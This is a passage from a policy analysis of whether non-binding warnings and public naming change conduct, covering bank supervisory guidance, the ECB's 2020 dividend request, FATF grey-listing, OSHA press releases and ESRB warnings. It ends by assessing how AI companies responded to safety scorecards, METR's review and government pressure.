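| Construction and land | −2.5 | No significant change |
| Business loans | No significant change | −0.7 |
| Home loans | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Consumer loans | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Bassett and Marsh also reported that, after the final text, property lending grew over 2 percentage points a quarter more slowly at banks above the threshold than at other banks, or about 8 points a year. That gap overstates the effect of the guidance, because 0.9 points of the quarterly difference existed before the final text. The remaining 1.2 points are still substantial, given that property lending in the sample grew by an average of 2.2% a quarter. A bank with $310 million of property loans would have had about $14 million less after a year than it otherwise would have.

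The obvious objection is that banks with the most property loans would have cut back hardest when the market crashed in the financial crisis, whatever regulators had written. Bassett and Marsh replied that such banks had not done so during and after the 2001 recession, but that recession did not involve a property crash.

The evidence from the draft period is more convincing because it came before the crisis. Banks also began tightening standards for commercial property loans in early 2006, well before they did so for small-business loans or prime mortgages. The 2006 construction figure needs more caution than the others because US homebuilding was already falling that year.

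The guidance came too late to prevent much of the damage. Commercial property loans at small and medium-sized banks kept growing as a share of assets until just after the recession began in December 2007, partly because banks had already promised to make many of the loans. More than 35% of the banks above the 300% line at the end of 2005 later failed or merged with another bank. *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (Friend, Glenos and Nichols, 2013) also documented many failures among highly concentrated banks. These findings support the regulators' diagnosis but provide little evidence on whether their guidance helped.

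Some of the risk also moved within the banks. After the final guidance was issued, banks above the threshold expanded consumer and home lending faster than other banks, just as the housing market was collapsing. They also slowed their lending to businesses, which the guidance did not target. Discouraging one kind of loan can therefore change a bank's other lending, even if no customer moves to a nonbank.

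### Dividends in the pandemic

On 27 March 2020 the ECB asked euro-area banks not to pay dividends or buy back shares until at least 1 October, so that they would have more capital to absorb losses and keep lending. In *Supervisory Policy Stimulus*, Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza (2023) used the ECB's confidential surveys to compare what banks had planned to pay with what they paid.

Of the 99 banks in the study, 75 had planned a dividend. Of these, 53 (71%) paid nothing and 11 (15%) paid the full amount. Dautović and colleagues reported that all banks complied except a few that had already committed to pay. By September 2020 banks had held back €11.8 billion.

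Some of that money would have stayed in the banks anyway. The plans dated from before the pandemic, and a board that expected heavy losses might have cut its dividend without being asked.

Dautović and colleagues measured the effect on lending by comparing loans from different banks to the same company in the same quarter. If a company wanted more credit because of the pandemic, that affected all its banks, so differences in their lending were more likely to come from the banks themselves. The data covered about 541,000 companies from early 2019 to early 2021.

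A bank's lending growth was 4.4 percentage points higher for each percentage point of risk-weighted assets it held back (standard error 1.0). The 53 banks that paid nothing held back an average of 0.47% of risk-weighted assets, which implies about 2.1 percentage points of extra lending growth.

The benefit was 7.3 points for loans with a government guarantee but only 1.9 points for loans without one, so banks lent the extra money mainly where the state shared the risk. Companies with only one bank, most of them very small, saw no significant benefit, and including them lowered the overall estimate by about 30%.

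These estimates show what banks did with the capital they kept, but not that a request works as well as an order, because an order to withhold the same dividends might have produced the same lending.

Dautović and colleagues studied lending, not share prices. In principle, withholding a dividend should do a bank's shareholders little harm, because they still own the money. If a bank worth €10 billion delays a €500 million dividend by a year, and investors discount future payments at 10%, they lose about €45 million, or 0.5% of the bank's value. A much larger fall in the share price would suggest that investors doubted they would ever get the money, or thought the ECB knew of losses that they didn't. Any such reaction would be hard to isolate in late March 2020, when news about the pandemic and government support was moving bank shares every day.

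### Words and the power behind them

There is no sign that the words of the 2006 guidance alone affected property lending at banks below the threshold, which faced little threat. If the guidance had worked by persuading bankers that property loans were dangerous, these banks should have cut back too. Their property lending did grow about 0.9 points a quarter more slowly during the draft period than Bassett and Marsh's model would otherwise predict, but their business lending, which the guidance didn't cover, slowed by about 1.0 points.

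The timing also fits this. Banks far above the threshold began to shrink their property lending as soon as the draft came out. Banks near the threshold waited for the final text, perhaps because they hoped lobbying would raise the threshold. If the analysis had convinced them, they would have had no reason to wait.

Banks also seem to have paid more attention to examiners than to the text of the guidance. The regulators said publicly that the thresholds were not limits, but bankers feared that examiners would enforce them as limits. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners had often treated them that way.

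The leveraged lending case offers a similar comparison. Nonbanks could read the same guidance, but no examiner would downgrade them for ignoring it, and they lent more. The banks' retreat also left them more customers, so the regulators' arguments may have had some influence on them, but too little to outweigh that opportunity.

The dividend request may be an exception. A bank that cuts its dividend alone can look troubled, so a cautious board may pay out money it would prefer to keep. When the ECB asked every bank at once, a cut no longer set any of them apart. This could work without a threat, much as political cover does for a willing regulator. But all the banks in the study had a supervisor who could put pressure on them, so the study has no group that received the request without the threat. The ESRB also asked national authorities to restrict dividends, but only in late May, so its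 request can't explain what banks did in the first two months.

### Clear requests and their legal cost

The ECB's request was the clearest of the three and the easiest to check, because a bank either pays a dividend or doesn't, and the ECB surveyed the banks about their plans. No other firm could take over a bank's dividend payments the way nonbanks took over leveraged loans, and banks could only postpone them.

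The ECB's decision in July 2020 to extend the request until at least January 2021 also seems to have helped. The effect on lending was concentrated in the third quarter of 2020, and Dautović and colleagues thought this was because banks used the extra capital only once they knew they would keep it for longer. The effect had disappeared by the fourth quarter, although the request was still in force.

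An ESRB warning is at a disadvantage because a regulator can respond with almost anything and say it has acted. A recommendation is more specific, which may be one reason Germany responded to its recommendation faster.

But specific guidance can run into legal trouble. The GAO found that the leveraged lending guidance counted as a rule, which the regulators should have submitted to Congress but never did. In November 2025, members of a US House committee complained that examiners had kept enforcing it after that finding, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). The OCC and FDIC withdrew the guidance the following month.

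The principles that replaced the guidance are much vaguer, and each bank now decides what counts as a leveraged loan. Examiners still review banks' lending standards and loss reserves, according to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), but banks no longer have a common limit to stay within. If clarity was what mattered in 2014, banks' leveraged lending should now rise even though examiners have kept their powers.

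The ECB can overrule national authorities on capital buffers but not on mortgage limits, which allows a rough test of whether this power is part of why regulators respond to warnings. If it is, euro-area countries should be quicker to raise buffers than to limit mortgages. Germany fits this pattern, but buffers are also easier to defend to voters. A fair test would therefore need to include countries outside the euro area, such as Sweden and Norway, where the politics are similar but the ECB has no such power.

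## Public naming of countries and firms in other fields

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Countries have rewritten their laws to stay off its lists, even though it can't fine a bank or overrule a government. If naming can change government policy without enforcement power behind it, the effect should be easiest to see here.

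### A list that banks enforce

FATF publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have serious gaps in their rules but are "actively working with the FATF" to close them, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025). The blacklist names the few countries that don't cooperate, and FATF can ask other countries to take measures against them. FATF doesn't ask for measures against grey-listed countries, so the grey list harms them only through how others react to it.

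FATF puts a country on its grey list after an evaluation that takes at least a year. Experts visit for about two weeks and then negotiate a report with the government. FATF's members then decide what to do. A listed country commits to fixing its problems by agreed deadlines, and FATF updates the list every February, June and October.

Many banks react through their software. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that banks' payment systems contain a table of risky countries, which the banks typically update when FATF publishes. An employee may then have to check payments that used to go through automatically, which is slow and expensive. Some banks stop dealing with the country altogether.

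In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) concluded that banks had moved money away from listed countries. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, then looked at all types of foreign investment, using a machine-learning method to choose the most relevant controls from 2,842 candidates. The estimates differ widely.

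| Study | Countries (grey-listed) | Estimated change around listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 (10) | Bank inflows fell by about 15% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 (28) | Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 (45) | Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of GDP |

The last two studies measured both flows and GDP by quarter. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the estimated quarterly loss is about $1.9 billion in Kida and Paetzold's study and $325 million to $650 million in Lagarda and Verastegui's.

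The higher figure is probably too high. Grey-listing accounted for only about 0.7% of Kida and Paetzold's observations, and the result depended on the period they counted around the listing. With one quarter on either side, the estimated fall in inflows was 4.8% of GDP, and with four it was 8.2%. A longer window can capture slow reactions, but also more unrelated problems. Inflows had also begun to recover within a year.

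Morse's estimate is fragile too, because it is based on ten listed countries. In a sample of all 47 countries FATF listed in the period, the fall is only 2% to 3% and not statistically significant. Banks may not need the list much, because they already have dozens of other official lists to check and can buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist firms.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied the most listed countries and had the best design. They looked for a sudden break in inflows in the quarter of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP. Countries joined the list on different dates, so a single piece of world news can't explain the break, although it might explain changes that followed the ESRB's warnings. The break could still reflect local events, such as a banking scandal. The fall in bank inflows became statistically significant only after they adjusted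 for conditions such as US interest rates.

Kida and Paetzold cited similar evidence from payment records, which showed that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't change consistently. A modest loss of inflows therefore seems likely, at least in some countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in the economies most open to foreign trade and capital. Most of the countries that the ESRB has warned about housing are rich, and their banks would be harder to cut off.

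### Whether the new laws change anything

Morse found that FATF's lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. The pressure was partly domestic. In Thailand and the Philippines, banks and other businesses that stood to lose from a listing pushed for new laws, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of Morse's later book.

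Fear of FATF greylisting may matter more than the harm it does. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes people using the prospect of economic damage as a "strategic tool" to get governments to comply. A finance ministry that expects to lose 7.6% of GDP in foreign money will act, even if the true figure is 1.3%. This suggests that a warning could influence policy without moving prices, as long as officials believe it might move them. That belief could fade if enough countries were listed without harm.

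Countries may also pass these laws because they worry about money laundering itself. Nershi (2021) set out to test this rival explanation in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*. The timing of listings only partly separates this concern from the effect of being listed, because a country with a laundering problem is more likely to be listed.

It is much less clear that the laws reduce crime. Zerden pointed out that Morse didn't test whether illicit money flows fell, and that Morse called this a crucial question for further study. When researchers posed as customers meant to look suspicious, many banks around the world were willing to serve them, including some in the largest financial centres. Lagarda and Verastegui cited work arguing that listing can trap poorer countries in superficial compliance while still costing them money.

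Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that leaving FATF's list brings back only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows. If a listing cost a country inflows worth 2% of GDP, the country would still be missing 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP after doing everything FATF asked. Banks that have closed their accounts in a country are slow to reopen them. Countries therefore have more reason to avoid being listed, but less to gain from reform once they are on the list.

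### The EU's list of tax havens

In 2017 the EU published a list of countries that it thought were doing too little against tax avoidance. It had screened 92 countries and listed 17, including South Korea, Mongolia and Namibia, according to Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues.

*Name and shame?* (Polakova, 2018) is an event study of multinational companies with subsidiaries in tax havens. Their shares fell when the list of havens came out on 5 December 2017. The fall was largest for companies with subsidiaries in havens that investors could not have expected to see on the list, which is good evidence that the list itself caused it. Retailers lost more than other companies, perhaps because investors feared that customers would object. Polakova, who now publishes as Rusina, summarised the result for general readers in *Public shaming is a costly affair for corporations* (Rusina, 2018). But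 all the companies received the news on the same day, so the study has the same main weakness as event studies of the ESRB's warnings.

The havens themselves changed little. Collin's World Bank working paper, *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting*, found only limited improvements in tax governance four years after the list began, and no clear effect on offshore wealth or the profits companies shift abroad. According to IFC Review's *Three years after the EU blacklist arrived what has changed*, countries that the EU selected for review were no more likely to adopt country-by-country reporting of companies' taxes. They were also no more likely to sign the main convention on sharing tax information, although the EU had often told them that not signing was a problem.

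Investors reacted to the list, but governments mostly didn't. One reason may be that the cost fell on people with little influence over the listed governments. If a European retailer's shares fall because it has a subsidiary in Mongolia, its shareholders lose money but can't change Mongolian law. The company could close the subsidiary, but that would put some pressure on the government only if many companies did the same. In Thailand and the Philippines, the people who feared the cost could lobby the lawmakers.

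Critics also questioned the list's fairness. Brookings' *Did the EU's attempt to name and shame tax havens into behaving* reports that tax havens called the list arbitrary and campaigners called it too narrow. The EU screened only countries outside the EU, so tax havens among its own members could not be listed. A government that thinks a list is political can defy it with little damage to its reputation at home.

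Powerful countries can also stop a list from taking effect. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own money-laundering list, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, and EU governments rejected it. Zerden noted that Morse used this failure to show how unusual FATF's standing is. FATF has listed allies of its most powerful members, including at least 18 official US allies.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

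The best evidence that publicity changes conduct comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). It didn't announce the rule publicly.

A workplace that OSHA fines $41,000 is probably much like one it fines $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference in publicity to compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of the fined ones. OSHA had inspected and fined a workplace in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the publicity.

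Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Nearby workplaces then had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.73 per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26), or 73% of the 2.36 average without a press release.

An OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). In the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release on firms it didn't mention. The 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 or more, but counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres. Johnson's 2022 slides showed effects up to 50 kilometres away, which probably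 explains much of the increase.

The result for injuries is harder to believe. In the draft, areas around workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a serious accident over three years, 47% below the average. But only about a quarter of these areas had a press release because of the cutoff, so each press release would have to prevent about 0.5 accident inspections, but the average area had fewer than 0.3. There may well be an effect on injuries, but it must be smaller than this.

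Johnson found improvements only where unions were strong. Workers there could use the bad publicity, or the threat of it, to demand safer conditions. Areas with strong unions also differ from other areas in ways that could matter, but Johnson tested other explanations and found little support for them. For example, if managers had used the press releases to learn what inspectors looked for, they should mainly have fixed the violations the releases described, but other violations fell at least as much.

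It is less certain that the named firms improved. The estimates indicate that they did, but Johnson had few repeat inspections and called the results suggestive.

This is the strongest support for the ESRB reviewers' claim that the threat of a warning changes policy in countries that never receive one. It also shows that simply comparing named firms with their neighbours can give badly wrong results. If violations fall by 60% at the named firms and by 73% at their neighbours, someone who uses the neighbours as a control group will conclude that naming increases violations.

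OSHA's press releases are only partly comparable to ESRB warnings. The releases describe violations of the law that carry a fine, so a manager knows how to avoid being named, whereas a regulator has to guess when the ESRB will consider a housing market too risky and the policy response too weak.

### What a safety board's acceptance rate measures

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the accident investigator that Ehrmann and Schure compared with the ESRB, publishes how often recipients accept its non-binding recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Each year's figure probably covers all past recommendations, since the rate barely changes over 20 years.

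The results looked weaker in more recent decisions. The NTSB closed 610 recommendations to the US Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard from 2007 to 2012, according to its charts in *DOT/USCG Closed Recommendations* (2012). It closed 381 of them, or 62%, because the recipient had taken acceptable action. The other 38% weren't all refusals, since the board also closes recommendations that have been overtaken by events or replaced by newer ones, according to its *Status Explanation*.

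The NTSB rates an open recommendation "acceptable" if the recipient plans to do something that would comply, even if it has not yet acted. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The eight recommendations that the NTSB (2019) announced it had closed from its priority list had been open for an average of about six and a half years, based on their reference numbers, and the oldest dated from 2004. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB* reported that after the first year of the next priority list, the board had closed eight recommendations and 167 were still open.

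Croatia's new mortgage limits came 43 months after the ESRB adopted its warning, which doesn't look unusually slow by this standard. The NTSB also makes specific requests, and some agencies are legally required to answer them. The pipeline regulator PHMSA is one, according to its *NTSB Safety Recommendations*. NTSB requests are therefore more like ESRB recommendations than ESRB warnings.

None of these figures measures the NTSB's effect. A recommendation often follows a fatal crash, when airlines and regulators have their own reasons to act. The board can also raise its acceptance rate by recommending what recipients already intend to do. But it has a clear advantage over the ESRB in grading responses, because the agencies that receive its recommendations don't vote on whether they did enough.

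### When the ranking becomes the target

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about the ranking, and some set targets for it. A country could climb by changing the rules the bank measured, whether or not business became easier.

The people who compiled the ranking eventually came under pressure. An outside investigation found that World Bank staff had altered data to improve China's position in the 2018 edition, raising it from 85th to 78th. The investigation also examined irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The bank ended the report in September 2021.

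The ESRB's warnings are less exposed to this because they contain no ranking, but its compliance grades are more exposed. A country can earn the top grade with a good explanation, as Germany and Austria did, so officials will put more effort into the explanation when the grade matters more to their country.

### What ESRB warnings lack

FATF's grey list and OSHA's press releases both name a target, give that target or its peers a way to avoid further trouble, and are issued repeatedly. In both cases, somebody other than the publisher makes the bad publicity damaging. The ESRB's housing warnings also name a target, but they are weak on the other three features.

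| Feature | FATF grey list | EU tax list | OSHA press releases | ESRB housing warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | A country | A country | A workplace | A country |
| How to escape | Complete an agreed plan | Commit to tax reforms | Obey the safety rules before an inspection | Not specified |
| How often | Three times a year | Regular updates | After most large penalties | Once, with reassessments years apart |
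| Who imposes the cost | Foreign banks | Investors in multinationals | Workers and unions | Nobody reliably |

The general warnings of 2022 and 2026 lack even the first feature. They went to the whole EU, so no government had to explain why it had been warned when its neighbour had not.

The lack of a way off the list may matter most. A minister who risks political support by imposing a lending cap would want to announce that the country has been removed, but Bulgaria and Croatia apparently never got a public verdict that named them.

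These four features don't guarantee that public naming will work. They come from a handful of cases, and the EU tax list had a version of each but achieved little. It also seems to matter whether the people hurt by being named want the policy that would end the harm. Thai bankers wanted a money-laundering law because it would make foreign payments easier. Banks in a country with a housing boom have less reason to want a mortgage cap, which would reduce their business. If an ESRB warning made their funding more expensive, some might accept a cap to have the warning lifted, but there is little sign that warnings affect funding costs.

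The ESRB could fix some of this without new powers by keeping a public register of its warnings, as the NTSB does for its recommendations, and marking each one as open or closed with a reason. Governments would then have a way to get warnings closed, and journalists would have regular updates to report. But the board's members would also have a stronger motive to close warnings about their own countries early, so someone else would need to decide when a warning is closed.

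## How AI companies have responded to public criticism and outside reviews

Public criticism has probably led AI companies to disclose more about how they manage risk. There is much less evidence that it has changed which models they build or when they release them. Governments have changed some releases, but they could do more than criticise.

A company under pressure can disclose information, change a written policy, or change how it develops or releases its models. Disclosure is usually the easiest of these, so it is the most likely response to weak pressure.

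### A repeated scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

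The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded seven companies in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. For each edition, outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the average of these grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Seven companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
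|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose by 0.24 points and then fell by most of that amount. Neither change is much evidence about the companies, because the scores also depend on the reviewers and the indicators they use. The panel went from six experts to eight and then seven, and the number of indicators went from 33 to 35 and then 37. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and then lost 0.55 without ever publishing a safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will manage severe risks. In December 2025 the reviewers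 had given Chinese companies some credit for practices that Chinese law requires.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, another repeated scorecard, doesn't show steady improvement either. Stanford (2025) announced that transparency had declined since 2024, although changes in the companies scored or the questions asked could explain part of the decline.

### Which requests the companies met

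The institute also makes specific requests of each company, which are easier to follow up than a grade. The table compares some of its July 2025 requests with what it found a year later.

| Request | Company | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Had published a partial policy |
| | Google DeepMind, Meta | Had shared some details but published no policy |
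| | xAI | Had published no policy |
| Strengthen a draft safety framework | xAI | Had published a framework, but with no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Had published none |
| Publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | All | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three companies |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most promising case. In July 2025 AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, started a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and groups signed its appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, which cited the institute's findings. Anthropic published its policy that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it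 covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks.

AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. OpenAI had published its own in October 2024 after a damaging public row, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* If AIWI is right, it is more likely that the campaign and the index prompted Anthropic's decision.

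But regulation may also have played a part. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety law that protects whistleblowers, in September 2025, according to a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). The EU's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the same sheet. Anthropic had also told the institute in a survey response that it expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so the plan predated the December grades.

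In December 2025 the institute asked Meta to complete its company survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. This is a much smaller response, but it has the fewest other explanations, because no law required it and nobody else had much reason to ask for it. However, xAI stopped answering the survey in the same edition, so the number of companies taking part stayed at five. The institute had presented that number as a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

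No company appears to have publicly credited the index with a change in its practices. This is weak evidence that the index had no effect, since a company would rather present a better policy as its own idea.

### Pledges that became weaker

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* records that the company updated its scaling policy in February 2026.

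Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. This happened even though each company had appeared in two or three editions of the index. The pledges might have weakened sooner without the index, but nobody can observe that.

Competition is a plausible reason for the retreat. A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy loses little if its rivals don't follow, but one that pauses development alone may lose customers and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Criticising one company at a time can't satisfy that condition.

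### Promises made to governments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including on safety testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence, made public by each company, that it had met them by the end of 2024.

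The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple lowest at 13% (four). Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, perhaps because they had more time, but they were also mostly the leading developers, with more resources and public attention.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and keep secret how it does so for security reasons. Some of the signatories also largely don't develop models.

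Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so the scores partly measure how much companies chose to reveal. They also don't measure what the pledges changed, because a company that was already testing its models in 2022 would get full credit for continuing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

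There is less evidence on the 2024 Seoul summit. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there promised to publish safety frameworks. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had one. Z.ai had signed the commitments but still did not have a framework.

The pledge can't explain all five, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the summit. The pledge is more likely to have influenced Meta and xAI, which published theirs later, but the institute noted that companies were expanding their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States.

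### METR and Anthropic's threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

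METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold.

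Publicity may have had little to do with Anthropic's response, even though it came five days after METR's public criticism. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it presumably knew the main conclusions before the public did. METR had also spent 11 weeks examining the company, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If METR changed Anthropic's mind, it could have done so in private.

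The filing also suggests a legal motive. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving out important information, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the statement regardless of what METR published. Comparing the amended filing with earlier drafts would help show when the company decided to make the statement.

Anthropic also did not fully accept METR's criticism that the July models might already have crossed the company's threshold. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a large enough speed-up, and the filing relied on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

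METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica reported that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

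In its announcement, Anthropic disclosed to investors where it stood under an existing policy, but this is not evidence that the company slowed its research.

### The leaked bill

A few weeks earlier, criticism had quickly led to a promise. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

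The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In an October article on the backlash, The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten. The timing and the explanation both suggest that the criticism influenced this decision, although a company that wants to pass a bill expects to revise it anyway.

The promise covered only the conflict with state laws, not the licensing and court provisions. "Not precise enough" also implies that critics had misread a badly worded clause. A clearer clause could override just as many state laws, so the promise to rewrite it is only weak evidence of a changed policy.

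### A reported request to pause encryption research

The Trump administration, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly asked AI companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. It was unclear whether all the companies paused the work, according to VandeHei.

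On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

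On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency may have asked for something narrower than a pause, or it may not want to admit to a request that the companies declined.

This looks like partial success for official pressure, but the evidence is poor on both sides. A company could have paused quietly, since nothing in the statement confirms that the research continued. The companies also had their own reasons to restrict access, because anyone who stole the findings could use them against the companies and their customers. They have brought forward their own systems' switch to newer encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

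Public criticism can't explain much of this, because the talks had been going on in private since the summer and the main news reports came out only in December. By then the companies had probably taken at least some of the measures they described.

### When a government can block a release

Governments have changed when and to whom companies release their models. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI then limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. It released the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

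OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen the government issue an order to a competitor. The case resembles US banks' response to supervisory guidance, where the supervisors' power seems to have mattered more than the guidance itself. It is therefore a poor guide to what a scorecard or a critical review could achieve.

Official pressure can fail too. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company may give up a valuable customer when the customer's demands conflict with its stated principles, or when giving in would damage its reputation with others.

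### Why disclosure is the best-documented response

The cases differ in how much the company changed and in how many other explanations there are.

| Response | Kind | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta completed the institute's survey | Disclosure | Few |
| Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy | Disclosure | Regulation, existing plans |
| Anthropic said it had met its research threshold | Disclosure | Duties to investors, new forecasts |
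| Meta and xAI published safety frameworks | Changed written policy | The Seoul pledge, legal deadlines |
| Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its bill | Changed written policy (promised) | Ordinary drafting |
| Four companies weakened their pause pledges | Changed written policy (against critics' wishes) | Competition |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their encryption findings | Changed development | Their own security, private talks with officials |
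| OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview | Changed release | None needed, since the government asked for it |

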